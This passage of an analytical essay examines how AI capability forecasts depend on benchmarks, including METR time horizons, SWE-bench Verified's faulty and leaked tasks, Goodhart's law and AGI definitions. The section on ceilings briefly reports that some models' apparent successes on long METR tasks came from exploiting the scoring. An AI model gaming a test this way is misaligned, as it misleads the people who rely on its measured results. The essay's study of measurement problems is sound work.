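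The task set can matter even more. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and each factor of ten takes another year at the current pace. Its tasks are unusually tidy, because each has to make sense to a newcomer and have a result a program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the less tidy tasks METR has now tried. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

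Switching from automatic tests to human judgement can delay a forecast or leave it without a date. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. Suppose maintainers accept a share a of the work that passes tests, whatever the length of the task. For them to accept half of all attempts, the model's chance of passing the tests has to be 0.5/a. If they accept two-thirds of the passing work, that chance has to be 75%, which with GPT-5's slope makes the horizon 3.8 times shorter and delays the one-month task by seven months. If they accept only half, the model has to pass the tests every time. METR's curve never reaches 100%, so there would be no 50% horizon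 by the maintainers' standard, and the forecast would have no date until the acceptance rate improved.

Employers may set an even higher standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its composite index of AI capabilities.

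The estimates of how long humans take on each task, which the horizons are based on, are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This makes sense because multiplying every human time by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could change the slope as well.

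Multiplying human time by ten also doesn't always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and replaced the straight line in log₂(t) with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight line did. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But if the curve is also flat between a week and a month, models could cross that range in one release, and if it steepens there, the July 2027 date is too early.

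Lewis takes the doubts about scale further, arguing that the hours in METR's time horizon are better read as a description of which tasks a model can do than as an amount of intelligence. The horizon grows roughly exponentially with the total score on METR's tasks, so steady gains in score appear as exponential gains in time. It rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. If hours measured ability directly, that single upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, a conclusion few people would accept.

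### Ceilings, floors and straight lines

If scores on Humanity's Last Exam kept rising at a constant rate in percentage points, they would pass 100% in July 2027. Progress in points would probably slow long before then, because fewer questions would remain and those tend to be the hardest. A forecaster could easily mistake this for a slowdown in AI. The test would be approaching saturation, where the top scores are so near its ceiling that it no longer separates models.

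The ceiling may be lower than 100%. If 10% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that is always right will score about 90%, and a question on whether any model will reach 95% may never resolve yes. The wrong answers also affect forecasts for lower thresholds. On log odds with a ceiling of 100%, the exam's trend reaches 85% in March 2027. If the ceiling is really 90% and the forecaster calculates the log odds relative to it, the date becomes June 2027.

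METR's scale has no upper limit in principle, but its test has too few long tasks to measure the highest values well. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that interval covers about 13 months of progress, so a bet on whether a model exceeded 24 hours could depend on a handful of tasks. Metavert adds that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the model had exploited the scoring. Adding longer tasks can extend the range that METR measures reliably, but it changes the test while forecasts on it are still open.

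Cotra's forecast shows how far off a prediction can be even on a familiar measure. In January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by March. Faisal reports a horizon of one working week for November, which matches her 40-hour threshold.

Near the bottom of a scale, linear extrapolations err in the other direction and predict progress that is too slow. If a forecaster in October 2025 had assumed that the 2.5% score on the Remote Labor Index came from three years of steady progress from zero, and had extended that line, they would have predicted another 47 years to reach 41.3%, which actually took 13 months. Erdil (2025) had warned about this kind of forecast seven months before the index appeared, in the Epoch AI newsletter piece *What AI can currently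 do is not the story*. He expected the models of the time to do very badly on any good test of remote work, and thought that a linear extrapolation might put success decades or centuries away, which he called clearly unreasonable.

Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal level. He objects to using it for tasks that AI can't do at all, which he expects to provide most of the future economic gains. As evidence, he reproduces AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important nine years later.

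Erdil applies the same objection to economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of tasks (by wages) that language models could affect and assumed that automating 23% of those would pay off, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. With cost savings of about 15% on each, the gain is roughly 0.8% in Erdil's reconstruction. Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for AI slightly better than 2024's. But the 20% measures what one generation of models could do, and the result depends mostly on holding that share fixed for ten years. If it rose to 60% and nothing else changed, the gain would triple.

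Erdil's alternative is to reason from what a task requires. The human brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations per second and about 10^24 over the first 30 years of life, and AI developers can already match both. On this view, they still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that the total computing needed to find one lies somewhere between what researchers have used so far, probably 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP, and 10^45 FLOP, with every order of magnitude equally likely. He expects the cumulative total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 to 19 orders of magnitude in that range and gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then says the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm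 with more computing power.

This method avoids the mistake of treating a score near zero as a slow trend, but the choice of scale still matters. It assumes an even spread of probability over orders of magnitude and an upper limit, which comes from the physics of how much useful computation evolution could have done. If the limit were 10^40 and researchers had already used 10^30, the same calculation would give 30% before the discount instead of 20%. The method also can't be used to predict which test such a system would pass, or when a question about freelance projects or month-long software tasks would resolve. Erdil's own rule favours extrapolating the scores on the Remote Labor Index, where the best is now 41.3%. METR's staff found no successes in designing a useful AI evaluation, so there is no trend to extrapolate for that task.

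## When the test changes during the forecast

Forecasting from a trend line also requires the test to stay the same until the forecast resolves, and AI benchmarks seldom last that long. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, in August 2024. In February 2026, it advised developers to stop reporting scores on it. A three-year question written at the launch would still have had 18 months to run.

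Proxy drift, the change over time in how closely a metric follows its target, tends to develop in a similar way across benchmarks. When researchers first publish a test, few developers have prepared for it, so scores are a fair guide to ability. Developers then train their models on similar tasks because customers compare scores. The questions and answers also spread across the web and into training data, so models learn some of the answers. As scores climb, testers examine the remaining failures more closely and find faulty questions. The publisher then repairs, replaces or drops the test, while open forecasting questions still refer to the original.

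Both s and f, the chances of a yes with and without the target event, change before the forecast question closes. Leaked answers and narrow training raise f, while faulty test questions and developers who stop reporting scores lower s. Suppose the target event has a 50% chance, and a new benchmark has s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. A yes then raises the chance that the event happened to 90%. If s has fallen to 0.6 and f has risen to 0.3 by the time the forecast question closes, a yes raises it only to 67%.

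### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to fix the bug. The changed code then has to pass all of the task's tests, which the model can't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, while others check that the change broke nothing else.

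The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many faulty tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers checked 1,699 tasks for the new version, with three reviewing each task. OpenAI kept 500 of them.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

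Most of the faulty tasks had tests that were too narrow. In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tasks had tests that were too broad, such as one where the report describes a single bug in a number-theory function but the tests cover three.

OpenAI also looked for leaked answers by having GPT-5 question three other models (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) about every task over 15 turns. Each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced that setting.

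OpenAI concluded that gains on the test increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. The evidence for leaks is strong, but it doesn't show how much they raised scores. The six-point rise equals 30 tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved about that many near-impossible tasks, but earlier models may have solved some of them too.

Forecasters had expected higher scores. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for the end of the year was 88%. If the 82 faulty tasks are impossible without inside knowledge or a lucky guess, a model that solves all the others would score 418/500, or 83.6%. To reach 88%, it would have to pass at least 22 of the faulty tasks.

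Before OpenAI published its audit, Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had capped the scores. It put the error rate at 5% to 10% and noted that at least one model had solved 87% of the tasks. But some of those successes may have come from leaked details, so the 87% doesn't show that the tasks were sound.

*AI 2027*, a broader scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, also overestimated the top score, predicting that it would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the best actual score as 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. The group called this surprisingly slow. Across all the scenario's quantitative measures, it estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would move the final stage from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

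A score of 72% means passing 360 tasks, which left at most 58 more sound tasks to pass. The prediction required 65 more, so it could come true only if models passed some faulty tasks. The miss is therefore weak evidence that AI was progressing slowly. SWE-bench Verified was only one of the measures behind the 65% figure, so leaving it out wouldn't by itself put the scenario back on schedule.

Individual forecasters' track records suffered too. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecaster who came 10th of 413 in the 2025 survey did worst, relative to the others, on SWE-bench Verified, where he had predicted too much progress. A forecast can also closely match the result of a faulty test. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but Epoch AI had to correct the benchmark a few months later.

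Even while developers still reported the score, they didn't all run the same test. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. Suppose a model passes 358 of 477 tasks, or 75%. On the full set it would score between 71.6% and 76.2%, depending on how many of the other 23 it passed. The usual effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI, which leaves out 16 tasks, calculates that the omission would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

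The software around the model matters more. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the tools and limits it gives models on this test, and their scores rose significantly. A question tied to Epoch AI's figure could have resolved yes that month without any new model. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed".

OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Its search found some leaks in Pro too, but they were rarer and milder, and no model recalled a complete fix. How a question about the top score on Verified resolves now depends partly on which developers still publish their scores.

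A metric can also disappear. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion from medium to high, and the median forecast was 40%. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the question ended without an answer.

### New tests under old names

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of 3,000 questions. Scale Labs, one of its makers, now describes the test as having 2,500. The makers had used AI models with web search to find questions that a search could answer, then removed those questions and replaced some of them from a reserve. Artificial Analysis has since moved to HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the original as a legacy test. A question asking when a model will score 90% "on Humanity's Last Exam" could refer to any of these three versions.

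HLE-Diamond is one of nine tests in the firm's Intelligence Index, a weighted average that has changed repeatedly. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of the tests, removed another and changed the weights. An August update by Artificial Analysis (2026) made the grading more reliable, which raised scores slightly. The leading model, Claude Opus 5, then scored 63. A question written in July on whether the top score would pass 65 by the end of the year would still have been open when the grading changed and when the index later moved to version 5, which has a new set of tests.

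### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Some of this drift is accidental, but much of it happens because people try to raise the score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can stop a metric M from tracking the goal G behind it.

In the regressional variant, M equals G plus random noise, so picking the highest M also selects for good luck. Suppose ten developers each enter a model with a 60% chance of solving each of 43 problems, the number in FrontierMath Tier 4. The best of the ten will score about 71% on average, and the best of 50 such models will score about 76%, even though all the models are equally good.

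Manheim and Garrabrant say nobody can avoid this effect, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to correct, using Bayes' rule. Both are right in a sense, because an analyst who knows the size of the test and the number of entrants can estimate the winner's true ability, but a question about the top score still resolves on the observed score, which luck has inflated.

The extremal variant occurs when a relationship that held for ordinary scores fails for very high ones. When models solved 40% of SWE-bench Verified, most of the tasks they failed were sound, so a higher score meant better bug fixing. At 80.9%, about 95 tasks remained unsolved. If the model had passed none of the 82 faulty ones, only about 13 of those were sound, and most of the possible further gain had to come from passing faulty tests. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate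 than the regressional one, because the change can be sharp and come without warning.

In the causal variant, the person using the metric changes what produces it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which makes two tests agree less than they used to. Similarly, a developer might train a model on thousands of small Python bug fixes. The model's score goes up, but a customer who knows that earlier high scorers were good at designing large programs will expect too much of it. Leaked solutions also raise the score without improving ability, whether or not anyone intended it.

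The adversarial variant involves someone with different goals. Customers want a model that writes good software, while a developer may mainly want a high score for its launch announcement. The developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, which matters a lot for bets on leaderboards. Rewards can make this worse. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Similarly, a benchmark prize could lead someone to design a system for that one test and abandon it after collecting the money.

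*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional one is probably not what the original law was about. The economist Charles Goodhart was describing regularities that collapse when people use them for control, whereas the regressional effect comes from luck and can occur without that pressure. Forecasters still need to allow for luck, even if Goodhart's law doesn't cover it.

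The harm from optimising for a metric depends on how large its rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal, and that long tails, where very large errors are less rare, favour Goodhart's law. Suppose 99 models score within a few points of their true ability, the best of them at 85%, and one weak model scores 98% because it has memorised the answers. Choosing the top scorer then gives a worse model than choosing at random.

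### How little the public data overlap

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to forecast AI milestones from public records but found that doing so required strong extra assumptions. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, of which 35 are open-weight (anyone can download them) and 27 are closed.

One way to forecast AI is to estimate how much computing power developers will use in some future year, then read off the ability it should buy from a curve fitted to past models. That requires systems with both a training-compute estimate and a measure of ability, such as METR's time horizon. Costa's counts imply this breakdown:

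| Available data | Open-weight systems | Closed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and METR horizon | 0 | 7 |
| Training compute only | 35 | 1 |
| METR horizon only | 0 | 19 |

Only seven systems are usable for fitting the curve. Compute estimates are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. The gaps aren't random because they depend on what companies disclose. If developers became more secretive just as they learned to get more ability from the same compute, a curve fitted to those seven systems would overstate the compute that future systems need.

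The measurements also come from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Costa measures this concentration by adding the squares of each source's share. The total is 0.542, of which METR contributes 0.536. The inverse, 1/0.542 = 1.85, is the effective number of sources, so the record is slightly more concentrated than if two sources had each supplied half of it.

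Results from one programme can share the same mistakes. If the errors in any two of the 52 measurements had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 52 would be about as precise as the average of two independent measurements. METR's 73% share probably overstates the problem, though, because METR reports both a 50% and an 80% horizon for 26 systems, which makes 52 results, and derives both from the same fitted curve. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%.

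### Linking old scores to new ones

When a new version replaces a test, an analyst can try to convert the old scores by using systems that took both. Costa's linking equation is

g(Y_new) = α + β·g(Y_old) + ε,

where Y is the score, g is the scale (such as a logarithm), α is a constant shift and ε is the leftover error. If β = 1, the new test moves every score by the same amount on that scale. If β is larger, the new test also stretches the differences between systems.

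For seven systems measured on METR's versions 1.0 and 1.1, with g as the base-2 logarithm, β is 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). Leaving out any one system gives values between 1.126 and 1.275. A doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. If this ratio held across the whole range, a horizon that doubled every seven months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one. For the same models, a 32-fold increase would take 29 months on the new version instead of 35 on the old.

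The fit treats the old horizons as exact. If they contain independent random errors, those errors flatten the fitted line, so the true slope is probably steeper.

Costa's other comparison uses six systems that took both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and the harder MMLU-Pro. The slope is 0.98 on log odds, 1.04 on the similar probit scale, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 on logarithms. An analyst using log odds would conclude that MMLU-Pro is harder by about the same amount for every system, while one using percentage points would conclude that it spreads systems further apart.

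Suppose, for example, that two models score 80% and 90% on an old test and 60% and 77% on a new one. Before rounding, each model's log odds fall by exactly 1. A line that converts old scores to new ones then has a slope of 1.00 in log odds, 1.73 in percentage points and 2.16 in logarithms. All three lines fit the two models perfectly, but they convert other scores differently.

| Score on the old test | New score, by log odds | New score, by percentage points | New score, by logarithms |
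|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 8% | 22% |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 99% | 97% | 92% | 94% |

If a question required a score of 95% on the new test, a model that scored 99% on the old test would pass under the log-odds conversion and fail under the other two.

The slope near 1 for MMLU is weak evidence that log odds are the right scale. With so few systems, Costa's comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems scored on both of METR's versions, and about 23 scored on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning, so the two exams may not measure the same ability, whatever scale is used.

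One author carried out the audit, chose the systems partly for their usefulness to the planned forecast, and listed four known omissions. Its percentages describe only that sample. Developers know their own training compute, so they may be able to fit curves that outsiders can't. The finding that an analyst's choice of scale can change the slope depends much less on the sample, because it follows from the arithmetic.

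### Questions that outlast their benchmark

Suppose someone had asked whether any model would exceed a ten-hour METR horizon by a certain date, without naming a version, and the best model measured eight hours on version 1.0. If we assume for simplicity that the two versions agree at one hour, Costa's slope converts eight hours to about 12.3 hours on version 1.1. The question would resolve no on the old version and probably yes on the new one. The judge could not be sure of the conversion, because the interval for the slope alone gives a range of 8.4 to 18 hours.

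AI Futures Project had to adjust for METR's new version when it graded *AI 2027*. After the adjustment, the 80% horizon for coding was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, and at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory the group had originally published, which contained an error. Readers need to know both the version and the baseline to tell whether progress was ahead of or behind the forecast.

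Costa recommends that dated forecasts state the benchmark version, the rule for linking it to later versions, and the tools and computing budget the model may use. A question writer could also state the chance that the benchmark will remain unchanged until the question resolves. If a benchmark has a 30% chance each year of being revised or dropped, a three-year question has only a 34% chance (0.7³) of resolving on the version it names.

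Question writers can decide beforehand what happens if a test is revised or retired, but each option can distort the result. If the question stays with the old version and developers stop running it, the top score freezes and the question tends to resolve no, however good the models become. If the question follows the new version, a change in scoring may by itself produce a yes. Annulling the question avoids both errors, but publishers tend to retire tests after scores have become high, so annulment would leave too few yeses among the questions that are scored.

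## Forecasts of AI milestones under different definitions

A question about when AI will match people at everything remains valid even if a publisher retires a benchmark, but a seemingly trivial change in how it describes the milestone can move the forecast by decades.

### Every task or every job

The best evidence for this comes from a randomised comparison by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and gave random subsets of them different questions on the same topic.

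In one version, 1,714 researchers forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, 774 researchers forecast when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both versions excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and concerned feasibility rather than adoption by employers.

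Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation. These dates come from the averaged curve, not from the middle respondent's answer, although reports often call them medians. The average reached 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations, a gap of only ten years.

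The two answers don't fit together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. For any year t, therefore,

P(every occupation by t) ≥ P(every task by t).

Anyone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do every task by 2047 should think it at least as likely that AI will be able to do every occupation by then. But the average forecast from the group asked about occupations doesn't reach 50% until 2116, 69 years later. The same contradiction appears in all three rounds of the survey.

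| Survey | 50% for every task | 50% for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Even the trend in researchers' forecasts depends on the wording. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for tasks moved one year earlier, which suggests slightly more optimism about AI, while the forecast for occupations moved 28 years later, which suggests much less.

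Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences besides the definitions. One is that they asked only the "every task" group to assume that science continues without major disruption. This assumption is unlikely to explain much of the gap. If researchers gave machines a hypothetical 80% chance of doing every task by 2116 without disruption, the chance of a disruption severe enough to block automation until after 2116 would have to be 37.5% to lower that figure to 50%.

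The order of the questions may matter more. The "every occupation" group first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than people who have not.

Some respondents may also have assumed that "full automation of labor" requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's definition excludes that requirement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the milestone this way in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Busy respondents could have misread the definition too, since even careful readers with the paper in front of them did.

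Even under a fixed definition, the forecast date depends on how the question is asked. Half the respondents gave probabilities for set years, and the other half gave years for set probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two. As a check, respondents also estimated what share of the distance to human level their own field had covered since they joined it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years to human level, much closer to the direct forecast for tasks (24 years) than to the one for occupations (93 years).

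The 2023 round of the survey appears to be the latest. AI Impacts, the research group behind it, published a reanalysis in December 2024 and a guide to its methods in October 2025, the same month the paper came out in a journal. The 2047 forecast is therefore two years older than the journal publication date suggests.

### Four tests in one question

Question writers can avoid vague terms like "every task" by listing specific tests. Metaculus has two long-running questions of this kind. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier one, and the harder one is about "general AI". Each question has four main criteria, and a single system has to meet all of them.

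| Kind of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas (sentences with an ambiguous pronoun) | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on the MMLU exam |
| Problem solving | A 75th-percentile score on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | 90% on interview-level programming problems |
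| Learning or acting | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car from its instructions |

In a Turing test, human judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both. The criteria quoted in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* define an adversarial test as one in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.

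If T₁ to T₄ are the dates at which a system first meets each criterion along with everything before it, the question resolves at

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄).

If a question requires every criterion to be met, its chance of resolving yes by a given date can't exceed the chance of meeting the hardest one by then. If three of four tests are certain to be passed by 2028 and the fourth has a 30% chance, the question has a 30% chance of resolving yes by 2028.

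Opinions differ on which criterion will be met last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the weak question's four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent. By February 2026 the management scholar Ethan Mollick thought that only the Atari game remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He counted GPT-4.5 as having passed an equivalent of the Loebner test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. The question requires a single model to meet all the criteria, but a newer model could presumably pass all three of these tests. The arrival date of "weakly general AI" would then depend on whether anyone chooses to have a leading model learn the 1984 Atari game under the right conditions and publish the result.

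The Turing criterion remains unsettled because the contest used to measure it has ended. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, was last held in 2019, and no entrant ever won its silver medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on that contest. Five forecasters gave a median of July 2031, but the site resolved the question as ambiguous. Someone who correctly expected chatbots to become convincing within a few years therefore earned nothing for it.

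The question on weakly general AI could still be resolved after the Loebner Prize ended because it requires only a test "of the type" that would have won the prize. But whoever resolves the question must decide whether another experiment is equivalent to the discontinued contest. Metaculus' administrators treat the criterion as a demanding test, noting that Loebner judges had put Winograd schemas to the chatbots, so a study in which casual judges chat for five minutes may not count. On a related Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, the forecast from 791 forecasters was 60% when the question closed, and they had to wait for a ruling.

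The forecasts for weakly general AI resemble forecasts of such a ruling. In December 2024, the Metaculus median was December 2026. It was May 2027 in July 2025, October 2027 in October 2025, and June 2028 in June 2026, so the milestone stayed about two years away for 18 months. At its recent doubling time of 129 days, METR's time horizon would grow about 19-fold in 18 months.

If there were a 29% chance every year that somebody completes the tests and Metaculus accepts the result, the median would stay two years away, since 1 − 0.5^(1/2) = 0.29. That calculation doesn't depend on AI's ability. Forecasters may also have been too optimistic at the start, or slow to update, but this record is hard to reconcile with the idea that the date tracks how capable the models are.

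In the general AI question, the model car is probably the main obstacle, though the two-hour Turing test is another candidate. The car is the only physical task in either list. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis and run a law firm still fails if it can't control a robot well enough to assemble the car. The criteria could also be too easy in another respect. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would decide that the system that settles the question isn't really AGI. The worry is that a system might pass four set tests without being able to learn anything new. The market had only seven traders, but the worry is reasonable. In the earlier formula, the robotics requirement lowers s and the fixed list of tests raises f.

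The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 that October and February 2033 in June 2026. It returned to April 2030 after the autumn's results in mathematics. The criteria did not change, so the shift of nearly three years since June reflects forecasters changing their minds about AI, or perhaps a change in who was forecasting.

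### The 2026 forecasts side by side

Some of the most careful recent forecasts also give some of the latest dates for AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May survey of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and a majority of the panel must agree that it exists.

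The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, both assuming that the milestone arrives before 2100. Each group's median member gave that an 80% chance, so the experts' overall probability of the milestone by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Their overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between their 50% point in 2050 and their 75% point in 2065. That would put their unconditional median at about 2057, so quoting "2050" without the condition makes their forecast seem about seven years earlier than it is.

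A footnote in the institute's summary defines AGI differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other, because beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but covering "the vast majority" of tasks overall is easier than covering 90% in every occupation.

Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates, usually for looser milestones. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg, of Google DeepMind, defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including devising new scientific theories, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. In November 2026, the news aggregator Digg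 reported that Legg now gave a provisional 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028. Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, expects human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities within two to three years.

Two other executives, Nvidia head Jensen Huang and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, think AGI is already here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines statements they made in September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Neither gave a definition or a test. The society adds that no test for AGI is generally accepted, and its review shows how unreliable a single test would be. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

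| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Brockman | No definition given | Already here |
| Legg, minimal AGI | An agent handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests | June 2028 (as of June 2026) |
| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
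| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes four harder tests, one with a robot | April 2030 |
| Legg, full AGI | The whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

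Differences in definition don't explain the whole spread in the table. Legg's minimal AGI is clearly easier than the panel's milestone, but his full AGI is harder in most respects, since an AI that covers all human cognition, including developing new scientific theories, should also beat most accountants at accounting. If minimal AGI arrives around the start of 2028, Legg's forecast puts full AGI between 2031 and 2034, at least 16 years before the panel's experts expect their easier milestone.

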